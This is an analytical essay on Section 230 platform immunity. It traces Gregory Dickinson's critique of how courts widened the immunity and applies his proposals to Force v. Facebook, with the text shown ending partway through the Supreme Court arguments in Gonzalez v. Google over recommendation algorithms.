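# Gregory M. Dickinson on recommendation algorithms and Section 230 after Gonzalez v. Google

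## Section 230 and Dickinson's account of how courts widened it

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a 1996 United States statute that shields websites, apps and internet providers from lawsuits over what other people post on them. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Facebook. Courts have extended the shield well beyond libel, to claims about gun sales, sex trafficking and terrorism. More recently, plaintiffs have sued over recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses and orders posts, videos or contacts for each user, usually based on that user's past behaviour. A company that runs such software decides who sees posts it did not write, and the statute does not clearly address that role.

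Gregory M. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, traces much of the difficulty to judges' choices in the 1990s and 2000s. He also holds a courtesy appointment in computer science, the subject of his first degree. According to the University of Nebraska's faculty page, *Dickinson, Gregory M.*, he received his law degree from Harvard in 2010 and is a fellow of Stanford Law School's program in law, science and technology. He published a student note on Section 230 in 2010 and has written at least four papers on it since. In one of them, *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2021), he disclosed that he had represented members of Congress before the Wisconsin Supreme Court in a case on related matters. His fullest history of the law, *Section 230: A Juridical History* (2025), begins well before the internet.

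### Publishers and distributors before 1996

For centuries, a person who repeated a defamatory statement was as liable as the person who first made it, even with no reason to think it false. That rule became impractical once newspapers were reprinting wire-service dispatches they could not check. In *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933), a Florida court refused to hold a newspaper liable for reprinting one. Other courts adopted the same view and later extended it to radio and television. A conduit or distributor, meaning one who passes on another's words, was now liable only if at fault, for example because it knew the words were defamatory. Dickinson notes that some courts applied this lighter rule even to conduits that did a little editing.

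*Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) applied the distinction to an online service. CompuServe sold dial-up access to a collection of content that included Rumorville, a daily newsletter licensed from someone else. After Rumorville called a competitor a "start-up scam", the competitor's developer sued CompuServe and the newsletter's author. CompuServe did not review the newsletter before subscribers saw it, and the court likened the company to a library or a newsstand. As a distributor, it could be liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory statements.

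Four years later, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* came out the other way. An anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board had accused the securities firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family-friendly service and screened its boards for offensive posts. A New York trial judge concluded that this made Prodigy a publisher, answerable even for defamatory posts it knew nothing about. (Writers disagree on how harsh the publisher's rule still was. Dickinson calls it strict liability, while the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2024), in *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*, takes it to have required negligence. On either account a distributor was better off.)

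Under the ruling, a service like Prodigy that removed some bad posts became answerable for all the rest, while a service that removed nothing kept the distributor's protection. Christopher Cox, then a Republican congressman from California, read about the decision in the news and drafted a bill with Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon. Cox (2022) writes in *Section 230: A Retrospective* that the two wanted to stop the law from rewarding sites where "anything goes". The House adopted their measure by 420 votes to 4. The Senate had already passed a quite different proposal by James Exon of Nebraska, which made it a crime to put indecent material where minors could see it. Negotiators for the two chambers kept both measures in the same Act. The Supreme Court struck down Exon's indecency provisions in 1997, but Section 230 remained in force.

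### The text

The operative words, as they stand in the U.S. Code under the heading *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, are short:

- Under paragraph (c)(1), no provider or user of an interactive computer service may "be treated as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another" content creator.
- Under paragraph (c)(2), no provider or user is liable for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access to" material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even where the Constitution protects that material.
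- Paragraph (f)(3) defines the content creator, for which the statute's term is "information content provider". It is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

Dickinson reads these provisions as dividing the online world into creators who write content, services that carry it, and users who read it. Only the creators are liable for content. This scheme works without trouble for a libellous post on a message board. But he objects that much of the modern internet neither writes content nor merely carries it, and his examples include the algorithms that select and organise posts on social media.

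However, Section 230 defines the protected class of services to include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or organise it, so Congress had more than passive conduits in mind. Selecting content does not by itself remove a company from the protected class. The definition does not settle whether a lawsuit over that selection treats the company as the publisher of someone else's words.

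### Three choices by the courts

Dickinson describes three steps by which courts turned this text into a general immunity, and he calls the choice at each step "textually defensible, but questionable". He thinks judges went further than the text required, but he does not accuse them of defying it.

Courts first widened Section 230 by protecting services that make no effort to moderate. Paragraph (c)(1) does not require moderation, so the reading is easy to reach. But it makes paragraph (c)(2) largely redundant, since a service that is protected whether or not it removes content rarely needs separate protection for removing it. The reading also fits oddly with the provision's heading, "Good Samaritan". Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, remarked in 2003 that it makes services "indifferent to the content of information they host or transmit".

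Under the reading that courts did not adopt, only (c)(2) would create a new immunity, and only for services that moderate. (c)(1) would merely restate the old rule that a carrier of other people's words is not their publisher. Dickinson finds this reading plausible, "perhaps more plausible" than the one courts chose. The drafting history gives him some support, because the original bill placed the words of (c)(1) directly under the Good Samaritan heading instead of in a paragraph of their own. Rozenshtein adds that the congressional report on the final law spent half a page on Section 230 and discussed only its protection for services that restrict access to material. But (c)(1) is a flat prohibition, which counts against this reading. Congress could have undone *Stratton Oakmont* by providing only that moderating does not make a service a publisher, but it wrote something broader.

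The next issue was whether Section 230 protects a service that knows about a harmful post, and one case set the law for the whole country. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board. The post told buyers to call "Ken" at the Seattle home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran ran his business from that number and could not change it. AOL promised to take the post down, but more appeared, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call roughly every two minutes. He sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to post a retraction and failing to screen out repeats. He argued that Section 230 had abolished only a publisher's liability, and that AOL was still liable as a distributor because it knew about the posts once he reported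 them.

Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument for the Fourth Circuit in *Zeran v. America Online*. He reasoned that nobody can commit defamation without publishing something, so in defamation law a distributor is one kind of publisher, with a more lenient standard of fault. Once a service receives a complaint, it has to decide whether to leave the post up, and that is a publisher's decision. He also saw a practical problem, because services would have to investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about it, across millions of posts. A service could be liable for keeping a post but not for deleting it, so it would delete the post. Dickinson calls this the heckler's veto, in which anyone who dislikes a post can get rid of it by complaining. Wilkinson did not use the phrase, although the Sixth Circuit did in a later case that Goldman (2014) discusses in *Want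 To Encourage Gossipy Content Online*.

The court could instead have read "publisher" as the opposite of "distributor", as the judge in *Stratton Oakmont* had, and Zeran's suit could then have gone ahead. Dickinson grants that the text mentions no state of mind and that the court's reading is possible, but he thinks the narrower meaning is most likely correct, which makes this a firmer objection than his first. Rozenshtein agrees and also disputes the policy argument. The Congress that passed Section 230 also voted for criminal penalties on indecent speech, which would cause self-censorship of their own, so it is hard to believe that it found the chilling effect of ordinary tort suits intolerable. Justice Clarence Thomas made a similar point in a 2020 statement in *Malwarebytes v. Enigma*. Cox and Wyden, however, have both said that Wilkinson's reading was correct. Their view carries some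 weight, but they gave it more than two decades afterwards and could speak for only two of several hundred votes.

In the last step, courts extended the immunity to claims unrelated to publishing. The text permits this because (c)(1) is not limited to a particular kind of lawsuit. Courts ask whether a claim, whatever its label, would treat the service as the publisher of someone else's information, and they define publishing broadly. They could have limited the immunity to claims historically linked to publishing. The Seventh Circuit leaned toward that approach in 2010, when it reasoned that Section 230 might matter to defamation, obscenity or copyright but had no bearing on Chicago's amusement tax.

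Dickinson's main example of the downside of broad immunity is *Daniel v. Armslist*. In 2012 a court barred a Wisconsin man from possessing firearms. He found a pistol through Armslist.com, a site for private gun sales, and days after the order he killed his wife and two other women at the spa where she worked. The wife's daughter sued the site for negligence, among other claims. The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, an appeals court revived it, and in 2019 the Wisconsin Supreme Court dismissed it again. Dickinson compares this with a 1994 Ohio case, *Pavlides v. Niles Gun Show*, in which teenagers stole a handgun from a gun show and shot two police officers. The Ohio court asked whether the promoter could have foreseen such a crime and let the officers' claim proceed. Dickinson concedes that Armslist may have deserved to win, but he objects that the Wisconsin courts never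 reached the questions of foreseeability and care.

His criticism is strongest at this third step, because the reasons behind *Zeran* often do not apply to such cases. A claim that a company should have designed its app differently need not require anyone to review users' posts, and a heckler gains nothing from it. But those reasons do apply when the only available redesign amounts to screening posts, and the two kinds of case can be hard to tell apart.

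### Who counts as a creator

Since creators get no protection, plaintiffs can try to get around Section 230 by arguing that the service helped create the content. The words "in whole or in part" leave room for this argument. The leading decision is *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com* (2008), which concerned a site that matched people renting out spare rooms with people looking for one. Chief Judge Kozinski, writing for the Ninth Circuit, said the site had about 150,000 active listings when the case arose. The site required users to supply information that a landlord may not lawfully ask for in person or over the phone. The ABA Journal's *En Banc Court Puts Roommates.com on the Hook in Fair Housing Suit* reported that Kozinski distinguished such demands from information that users volunteer, and that the court allowed the discrimination suit to go forward.

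The court also needed a limit, because almost any website shapes what its users write. It held that developing content means "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness", in a passage that Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Affirms Immunity* (2008) quotes. Merely adding to the content generally does not count. A site can therefore create some of what it displays and still be protected for the rest. The partial dissent, as reproduced by Cetient, objected that the majority had confused whether the information was unlawful with whether the host was immune, and that to do so was "to rewrite the statute". The objection has some merit, since paragraph (f)(3) refers to the creation or development of information and does not mention unlawfulness.

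Courts elsewhere adopted the test anyway, and it has been lenient toward websites. TheDirty.com was a gossip site whose staff selected users' posts, edited them and added their own comments. A trial court treated the site as a creator, but the Sixth Circuit reversed in 2014. According to Proskauer's *Sixth Circuit Reinforces CDA Immunity* (2014), the court found that the site had contributed nothing material to what made the posts defamatory. Under the same reasoning, a platform that recommends videos by algorithm seems safe, since choosing a video for a viewer adds nothing to whatever is unlawful in it.

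Cox believes that the test limits immunity more than critics acknowledge. He points to *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), in which a site lost its immunity for posting private telephone records that others had obtained, and to *FTC v. LeadClick* (2016), in which an internet marketer lost it by advising the people who wrote the unlawful content. In his view, a website that is complicit "in any way" in creating unlawful content has no immunity. TheDirty.com is hard to reconcile with so broad a claim. The test also doesn't reach the conduct that worries Dickinson most, because a company can know about a wrong, and even want it to happen, without contributing to the content.

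### The defence of the broad reading, and Rozenshtein's doubts

Defenders of the broad reading first point to the volume of user posts. Cox and Wyden thought it implausible that a website could monitor everything its users posted when traffic ran to tens of millions of users. Cox argues that the case is stronger now, and he denies that Congress was protecting an infant industry that has since grown up. Dickinson accepts much of this. He credits Section 230 with sparing services a ruinous duty to review posts and with removing a motive to censor anything slightly risky. He also values how simple it is to apply in court. The complaint usually shows who wrote a post, so a judge can dismiss a weak case before the expensive exchange of evidence begins. Because the complaint seldom settles what a company knew, a rule that depended on knowledge would let many more cases continue, including bad ones,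 and small sites would be affected first.

Wilkinson also argued from the statute's goal of encouraging moderation. A service that screens its boards will learn of more bad posts, so liability for posts it knows about would give it a reason not to screen. Rozenshtein takes this argument seriously but doubts that it is decisive. He argues that services would receive complaints whether or not they screened, and that large companies already spend heavily on moderation because customers leave unmoderated platforms. He admits that smaller platforms might close.

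Rozenshtein concludes that the text is ambiguous, and that Congress made it so by enacting two bills with conflicting aims as a single Act. He thinks the evidence favours the survival of distributor liability but claims only that the point is open. Dickinson, citing him, also calls the statute "thoroughly ambiguous", but they differ on how to respond. Dickinson's history is a guide for judges and legislators who may want to return to an earlier point where the law could have developed differently. Rozenshtein considers leaving *Zeran* alone, because so much of the economy has grown up around it. He also considers a bolder option, in which courts read the immunity narrowly so that technology companies press Congress to write a clearer law. He concedes that this could do a lot of damage before Congress acted.

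Rozenshtein finds the text no clearer on recommendations. In everyday speech, a publisher promotes its books as well as printing them, so a suit over a recommendation would treat the platform as a publisher, and Section 230 would bar it. In defamation law, publishing means passing on the harmful words, so Section 230 would not bar a suit over what the platform did beyond that. The Second Circuit had to choose between these meanings in *Force v. Facebook* in 2019.

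## Force v. Facebook: is recommending content the same as publishing it?

Between 2014 and 2016, Hamas attackers killed four Americans in and around Jerusalem and Tel Aviv and seriously injured a fifth. Yaakov Naftali Fraenkel, a teenager, was kidnapped and shot by a Hamas operative on his way home from school. Chaya Zissel Braun, who was three months old, died when a driver rammed a crowd at a train station. Richard Lakin died after an attack on a bus, and Taylor Force, a graduate student, died in a stabbing on the Jaffa boardwalk. The survivor and the victims' families sued Facebook in 2016 under the Antiterrorism Act (ATA), a federal law that lets victims of international terrorism sue those who aid and abet it.

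Facebook asked for dismissal before either side had gathered evidence, so the Second Circuit took the plaintiffs' allegations as true in *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019). The plaintiffs alleged that Hamas leaders and spokesmen kept open pages on Facebook, against the company's rules, and that the attackers read them. They also alleged that Hamas members had posted calls to kidnap Israeli soldiers before Fraenkel's kidnapping, and that Hamas posts had encouraged people to drive cars into crowds at light-rail stations before the Braun attack. They could not identify a particular post that had prompted the killing of Force.

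The plaintiffs also blamed two kinds of Facebook algorithms. The newsfeed algorithms used each user's past behaviour to predict which posts would interest them most. The friend-suggestion algorithms suggested new contacts based on shared groups, location, language, events attended and mutual friends. According to the plaintiffs, these algorithms spread Hamas's message to people who had not necessarily looked for it and introduced its sympathisers to one another. They argued that this was material support for terrorism, in addition to hosting the pages.

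### The majority's two holdings

Judge Droney, writing for himself and one colleague, first held that the claims treated Facebook as a publisher. He took the word in its ordinary sense of "one that makes public", which is the everyday sense Rozenshtein describes, and found that it covered giving Hamas a forum and failing to delete its pages. The plaintiffs replied that algorithms do something different from publishing, which they called matchmaking. Droney answered that all publishing matches readers with material. A website that puts an article on its homepage recommends it more strongly than one that buries it, and sites have long chosen what to show people by their location and language. Facebook's software might make more and better matches, but he thought it would turn Section 230 "upside down" if publishers lost their protection by becoming "especially adept" at publishing.

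The court also held that Facebook had not helped to create Hamas's posts. Under the material-contribution test, Facebook would have needed to contribute to what made the posts unlawful. It did not edit posts, and it required users to supply only a name, a telephone number and an email address. Its algorithms matched posts to users by the same factors whether the subject was "soccer, Picasso, or plumbers". Droney relied on a case about dishonest locksmiths who gave false locations to online mapping services. The D.C. Circuit held in that case that the services did not become creators of the false information by turning even vague locations into exact pins on a map.

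Two footnotes limit this holding. The plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Facebook promoted terrorist content mainly because of its subject. They suggested on appeal that the algorithms were "designed to radicalize", but the court refused to consider this argument because they had not developed it or included it in their complaint. A plaintiff with evidence of either might have a better case. The court did not decide whether Facebook had assisted Hamas, since the immunity made the question unnecessary.

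### Chief Judge Katzmann's telephone call

Chief Judge Katzmann agreed that Section 230 protected Facebook's decision to let Hamas have accounts, but he dissented over the suggestions. He imagined that an acquaintance calls you, a published author, and says he has read everything you have ever published or said online. He has done the same for another author and thinks the two of you would get along, so he gives you her photograph, her contact details and a link to her works. Over the next week he calls three more times with more names. Katzmann wrote that you might say the acquaintance "fancies himself a matchmaker", but he did not think this made him the publisher of the other authors' work.

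The majority replied that the caller would have no immunity anyway, because Section 230 protects only online services. That is correct, but it does not settle whether introducing people counts as publishing. Still, the story fits friend suggestions much better than it fits the newsfeed, because the caller passes on a link, whereas the feed displays the posts themselves.

Katzmann based his reading of the text on the word "the" in Section 230(c)(1), which says that a service shall not be treated as "the publisher" of information provided by another. He took this to protect the publishing of that information, but not the other things publishing companies do. A publisher that emails its readers to promote someone else's event is the author of the email. In the same way, he thought, a friend suggestion conveys Facebook's own message that this user will like this person. A series of such suggestions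 also builds a social network around the user, which he considered far removed from an editor's traditional work.

His dissent is narrower than this reasoning might suggest. He would have left the newsfeed and third-party advertising algorithms immune, along with the video recommendation algorithm, at least on the complaint's limited description of it. It is not obvious why he included the newsfeed, since putting a post at the top of someone's feed also implies that the person will like it. He also stressed that the ATA is unusual because it bases liability on providing services or personnel to terrorists. Defamation liability rests on publishing the words, so a person libelled on Facebook would still lose a suit against the company, however precisely it had targeted the post. Even under the ATA, he accepted that these plaintiffs might be unable to show that the suggestions had played any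 part in the attacks.

The Ninth Circuit sided with the majority's approach in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). It dismissed a suit over the death of a man who had bought drugs from someone a site's algorithm connected him to through its discussion groups. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Second Circuit Issues Powerful Section 230 Win to Facebook*, called the argument that algorithms fall outside Section 230 "nonsensical from the outset". That is too dismissive of Katzmann's point about friend suggestions, but the statute does favour the majority, because its definition of protected services includes software that picks and chooses content. The *Force* plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to decide whether "publisher" covers only traditional editorial functions, such as accepting or rejecting a submission. According to SCOTUSblog's *Force v. Facebook Inc*, the Court declined to hear the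 case on May 18, 2020.

### Hybrid wrongs

Dickinson criticises *Force* but does not say that Facebook's algorithms made it a creator of Hamas's posts. He thinks neither of the statute's categories fits. He writes about a company designing an app that teenagers predictably misuse: "Realistically it is neither, but Section 230 has no third option". He raises the same difficulty about algorithms that select and organise posts. He calls such cases hybrid wrongs, meaning harms that combine a platform's own design or conduct with what its users post. The abstract of his chapter *Section 230 and Social Media Immunity*, available on LexBlog, lists design choices, algorithms and business practices as the platform's contribution.

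On this view, the courts in *Force* should have asked how much Facebook helped. An ATA claim would ordinarily depend on whether connecting potential terrorists with Hamas leaders, and showing them radical literature, amounts to material support. It may not, but no court had to decide because the case was decided on who had written the posts. Dickinson cites the telephone call analogy in Katzmann's dissent for a similar point. His criticism goes further than the dissent, since he discusses the newsfeed and the friend suggestions together and does not exempt the feed.

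His best example of a hybrid wrong is *Doe v. Backpage.com* (2016). Three girls sued a classified-advertising site on which sex traffickers had sold them. They alleged that when a competitor, Craigslist, closed its adult section in 2010, Backpage enhanced its own "Escorts" section to attract the business. It removed advertisements that police had placed for sting operations, and it stripped out data embedded in photographs that could have helped investigators. Backpage charged for posting only in its adult section. The girls sued under a law that covers anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a trafficking venture. The First Circuit dismissed the case because the traffickers had written the advertisements and Backpage's motives made no difference. Congress amended Section 230 in 2018 to allow such suits, but only for sex trafficking.

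*Backpage* is a much stronger case for liability than *Force*. The girls alleged that the company wanted the traffickers' business and changed its site to protect them, while the *Force* plaintiffs described software that treated Hamas's posts like anyone else's. Someone could reasonably want a trial in *Backpage* but not in *Force*. Asking who wrote the posts doesn't distinguish the cases, because neither company did. This is the best evidence for Dickinson's complaint that authorship is the wrong question.

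### Replacing authorship with the burden of moderation

In *Rebooting Internet Immunity*, Dickinson proposes that Congress amend Section 230(c)(1) so that immunity applies only where preventing the alleged harm would require a service to "review and moderate information provided by another" content creator. A court would ask what the company would have had to do to prevent the harm. If the company would have had to check users' posts, the claim would fail. If it could have prevented the harm another way, such as by redesigning its app, the case would go forward under ordinary law, where the plaintiff might still lose.

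When a harm could have been prevented in more than one way, the court would divide the claim. Dickinson imagines an app that connects patients with independent doctors, one of whom gives bad advice. The patient could sue the company for failing to check that the doctor had a licence, but not for failing to review the advice.

The result would not change for ordinary complaints about users' posts. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a locksmith sued the review site over two bad reviews, arguing that Yelp was responsible because it had devised the star ratings and promoted the reviews on Google. Yelp would keep its immunity because it could have prevented the harm only by working out whether the reviews were true.

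Dickinson leaves the company's knowledge out of the test because he does not want to bring back the heckler's veto. His proposal is closer to *Zeran* than his criticism of that decision suggests, since a service that ignores a complaint would keep its immunity. He would withdraw immunity once a company had promised to remove a particular post. Yahoo made such a promise to a woman whose former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs. Yahoo then left the profiles up for another two months, even though removing them would have required no further review.

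The test applies clearly to *Lemmon v. Snap*. Snapchat offered a filter that printed the user's speed on a photograph, and teenage drivers used it at very high speeds to show off to friends. The plaintiffs argued that Snap, the app's maker, should have redesigned the filter after widespread reports of crashes. A federal trial court in California dismissed the case in 2020, reasoning that the filter was a neutral tool rather than content, so Snap had created no content and was immune. Under Dickinson's test, the claim would proceed because Snap could have changed or removed the filter without looking at any photographs.

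In 2021, the Ninth Circuit also let the *Lemmon* claim proceed under the existing statute, which raises some doubt about whether Congress needs to act in such cases. In *Toward Textual Internet Immunity*, Dickinson (2022) put more of the responsibility on judges. He wrote that courts had sometimes "ignored the distinction" between claims that a company designed its product badly and claims that it failed to review posts.

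### Applying the test to Force

Dickinson has not applied his test to *Force* in detail. He comes closest in a footnote in his 2025 history, where he lists the case among suits that challenge a company's design or its deliberate help to wrongdoers and do not demand that the company review posts. This suggests he would let the case proceed, but applying the test to each part of the complaint gives a less certain result.

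The claim that Facebook should have taken down Hamas's pages would fail, since Facebook would have had to find and review them. The claim about friend suggestions is more promising for the plaintiffs. Katzmann considered almost the same question, using a Ninth Circuit test of whether a legal duty would "necessarily require" a company to monitor content. He thought it would not, because Facebook could stop using the algorithms or modify them so that they no longer introduced terrorists to one another. Facebook could stop using them without reviewing any content. But to modify them as he suggested, it would need to know which users were terrorists. A few might be named on an official list, but much of the evidence about the rest would be in their posts.

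The newsfeed is harder still. Facebook could show posts chronologically, but people who followed Hamas's pages would still see its posts, so the change might not have prevented the attacks. If Facebook kept ranking posts by interest and tried to leave out Hamas's, it would have to distinguish support for Hamas from news about it or condemnation of it. Facebook's own rules on terrorist symbols draw that distinction, and applying it means judging individual posts. The posts would stay online, so this is milder censorship than deletion, but it is still content moderation.

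The outcome therefore depends on what counts as a redesign. Dickinson's test would bar a claim only if preventing the harm would "require" reviewing posts, and a company can always turn off a recommendation feature without reviewing any. Read literally, the test would let most suits over recommendations proceed. But few companies would give up their feeds. They would screen what the feeds promoted and exclude anything doubtful, which is the kind of self-protective censorship Dickinson wants to prevent. If courts instead assumed that the feature would remain, the newsfeed claim would fail, and the friend-suggestion claim probably would too. Dickinson's examples do not settle which assumption courts should make. Snap could drop one filter and keep its app, while his discussion of Yelp assumes that the site will keep publishing reviews.

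This kind of screening might add little to Facebook's burden. Its general counsel told the Senate that the company already compared uploaded images with known terrorist material, used artificial intelligence to find related accounts, and employed thousands of people to answer users' reports. But if a company's existing efforts became a reason to hold it liable, it would have been safer making none. That was the problem with *Stratton Oakmont*, and the Second Circuit rejected a similar argument from the *Force* plaintiffs for this reason.

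### The cost of litigation

Goldman's other objection to reform is procedural. In a 2019 essay that Dickinson discusses at length, Goldman argues that much of Section 230's value lies in ending suits early and cheaply, and that a more flexible rule would make results harder to predict and the defence more expensive. In *Force*, for example, the plaintiffs argued that dismissal was premature because discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, might show that Facebook had helped develop Hamas's content. The court dismissed the case anyway because the plaintiffs' own complaint showed that Facebook was immune.

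Dickinson answers that his test would preserve most of this advantage. The test does not depend on anyone's state of mind, and a complaint will often show whether the plaintiff is demanding that the platform review posts. He also thinks defenders of Section 230 exaggerate the importance of legal costs. A duty to review everything could destroy a platform, but somewhat higher legal bills would not. Shops, manufacturers and newspapers deal with millions of people and have no comparable immunity.

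Online companies would also keep their ordinary defences. In *Fields v. Twitter* (2018), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a claim that Twitter had supported terrorists, because the plaintiffs' injuries had no direct relationship to its messaging service. In 2019, the Sixth Circuit gave similar reasons for rejecting claims over an attack on a Florida nightclub, without ruling on Section 230.

He is equally sceptical of a 2017 study by NERA Economic Consulting, which estimated that weakening Section 230 would eliminate 425,000 jobs and cut annual output by $44 billion. The study based its figure for litigation costs on a $41.5 million copyright award against one company, MP3tunes, and did not account for the cases that companies would win on other grounds. He says the little data that exists suggests that technology companies' legal costs are in line with those of other industries.

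These answers work well for *Lemmon*, where the complaint shows that Snap could fix the problem without reading anyone's posts, but less well for recommendations. Whether Facebook could have stopped connecting Hamas's supporters without examining what they posted depends on how its software works, and Facebook holds most of that information. A judge could seldom decide this from the complaint, so the parties might need discovery just to find out whether the company was immune. Courts could still dismiss weak cases early for lack of causation, as they did with the suits against Twitter, but the savings would not come from Dickinson's test.

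## Gonzalez v. Google and Twitter v. Taamneh: the Supreme Court leaves Section 230 undecided

The Supreme Court had never interpreted Section 230 when it declined to hear the *Force* plaintiffs' case in May 2020. Later that year, it also declined to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma*, a dispute over security software that blocked a rival company's programs. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with that decision but wrote separately to urge the Court to consider, "in an appropriate case", whether the statute's text supports the immunity that platforms now have. As Dickinson recounts, Thomas doubted that it should cover platforms that knowingly leave unlawful content up or that seek out and curate such content. He also questioned its use against claims unrelated to publishing, such as suits over defective products.

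Dickinson wrote *Toward Textual Internet Immunity* (2022) in response. He argued that a closer reading of Section 230's text would expose companies to suits for negligence, defective products, conspiracy and antitrust violations. It would also remove immunity from a company somehow "responsible" for content, either because it knows a particular unlawful item is on its service and fails to remove it, or because it "intentionally" curates such material. But platforms cannot review everything they host, or even every complaint they receive, and he thought any claim that would require them to do so "should remain a nonstarter".

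In the statute's definition of a content creator, "responsible" refers to creating or developing information. Dickinson stretches the word to cover content that a service merely hosts. A company that leaves up a post it knows to be libellous may deserve blame, but it has not obviously created or developed anything. Curation fits the definition better, since someone who assembles a collection arguably develops it. Dickinson leaves the details to judges and suggests they borrow from the common law of conspiracy and joint enterprise.

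The two parts of his position are also hard to apply together to an automated feed. Facebook intends its newsfeed to rank posts, so in one sense it intentionally curates everything in the feed. If that were enough, Facebook would be responsible for every unlawful post the feed promoted and could protect itself only by checking every post, which is the duty Dickinson rules out. The two parts fit together only if the company must intend to select the unlawful material itself. YouTube would meet that standard if its staff picked out terrorist videos to promote or tuned its software to favour them, but not if the software ranked terrorist videos and cooking videos by the same measure.

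Basing liability on knowledge causes a similar problem. A company that has examined a video and found it unlawful can stop recommending it without reviewing anything else. But a company usually knows only in general terms that terrorists use its service, and it would have to search for their posts to act on that knowledge. If it need not read every complaint but becomes liable for what it learns from those it reads, it can also reduce its risk by reading fewer. Dickinson's 2021 proposal avoided this problem by not making liability depend on knowledge. The 2022 essay may differ because it considers what judges could do with the statute's existing wording, but Dickinson does not reconcile the two.

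### The case for reform by courts

Dickinson also had to explain why judges should act instead of Congress. *The Internet Immunity Escape Hatch* (2022) discusses the obstacles to legislation and the readings open to judges, and his 2025 history returns to both. Both parties want to change the law, but Democrats want platforms to remove more harmful material, while Republicans complain that platforms already remove too much conservative speech. Dickinson adds that legislators often lack technical expertise and hear a great deal from lobbyists who favor the current law.

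Dickinson argues that because judges created the broad immunity, they can also narrow it. Until the Supreme Court rules, the thirteen federal appeals courts and the fifty state high courts can each adopt their own reading, and the 2022 essay encourages them to experiment. One drawback is that the strictest court could set the rule for everyone, because a website operates in every state at once.

### Two attacks and one appeals court ruling

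On November 13, 2015, three gunmen from the Islamic State group (ISIS) fired into a Paris café and killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student. On January 1, 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov shot and killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, including Nawras Alassaf, a Jordanian. ISIS claimed both attacks. Gonzalez's family sued Google, which owns YouTube, under the Anti-Terrorism Act (ATA). Alassaf's relatives, the Taamnehs, sued Google, Twitter and Facebook.

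The Gonzalez family alleged that two of the twelve Paris attackers had posted links to ISIS recruitment videos on YouTube, and that one of the café gunmen had appeared in such a video. They said YouTube's algorithms recommended ISIS videos to users based on their viewing history. They also alleged that Google had approved some ISIS videos for advertising and shared the revenue with ISIS.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Reynaldo Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2021), Judge Morgan Christen decided both families' appeals, along with a third over a shooting in San Bernardino. The Gonzalez family argued that Google had breached a "duty not to support terrorists", the same duty that would stop Walmart from supplying ISIS with fertilizer or knives. Christen replied that the support in question was publication itself, so the claim treated Google as a publisher. She also concluded that Google had not helped to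 create the videos, since its rules prohibited them and its algorithms treated them like any other content. She compared YouTube to a search engine, which also selects material based on what the user does. The comparison is imperfect, because a user who receives a suggestion may not have asked for anything, unlike someone who types a query.

Section 230 did not bar the claim about advertising revenue. Christen reasoned that Google could stop paying ISIS without changing any of the content on YouTube. A court applying Dickinson's 2021 test would ask a similar question. But the claim failed under the ATA. Among other problems, the family had alleged only that Google wanted to make money, not that its payments appeared intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government.

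All three judges were concerned about the breadth of Section 230 immunity. Judge Marsha Berzon joined the ruling because precedent bound her, but she asked the full court to reconsider whether the immunity covers machine-learning algorithms that recommend content. Judge Ronald Gould dissented on this point and adopted Katzmann's view from *Force*. Christen thought any change should come from Congress.

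In *Taamneh*, the trial judge had dismissed the case without considering Section 230. The companies raised it on appeal as another reason to uphold the dismissal, but Christen declined to consider it. She held that the family had adequately alleged aiding and abetting, and revived the suit. The two families made similar allegations but got opposite results, largely because only one trial judge had ruled on immunity.

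The Supreme Court agreed to hear both cases on October 3, 2022. Jenner & Block's *A No-Decision Decision* explains that *Gonzalez* concerned how Section 230 applies to targeted recommendations, while *Taamneh* concerned liability on the merits. Supreme Court Opinions' *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2024), a podcast recording of the opinion, sets out the two questions in *Taamneh*, both about the ATA. The first was whether a platform "knowingly" gives substantial assistance merely because it could have done more to keep terrorists off. The second was whether a platform can be liable if nobody used it in connection with the particular attack.

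Dickinson blurs this difference in a footnote to his 2025 article. He describes *Gonzalez* as a case the Court took to resolve a Section 230 question but decided on other grounds, then writes "same" for *Taamneh*. That is wrong for *Taamneh*, because although the defendants had invoked Section 230 in the Ninth Circuit, the Supreme Court had not agreed to decide that issue. The slip makes the Court seem to have avoided the question twice, but it does little harm to his argument.

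### The arguments over recommendations

The Supreme Court heard arguments in *Gonzalez* in February 2023, the day before *Taamneh*. Eric Schnapper, the family's lawyer, argued that suggesting a video is a separate act from publishing it. He also argued that thumbnails, the small clickable pictures that lead to suggested videos, are partly YouTube's own content because YouTube helps make them.

The Justice Department took a middle position. It agreed with Google that Section 230 bars claims over hosting ISIS videos or failing to remove them, and it did not think that recommending a video made YouTube a co-creator of the video. But it argued that a recommendation is YouTube's own conduct, so a suit over the recommendation need not treat YouTube as the video's publisher. This resembles Katzmann's argument and fits Dickinson's idea of a hybrid wrong. The department's lawyer, Malcolm Stewart,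 stressed that a plaintiff who got past Section 230 would still have to prove a violation of the ATA.

Google replied that it had only recommended and conveyed what others had made. Like the *Force* majority's defenders, it could point to the statute's definition of protected services. In a brief filed with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a group of technologists disputed the distinction between displaying and recommending. A service with millions of items cannot show them all at once, so it has to rank them, even if it only puts the newest posts first.

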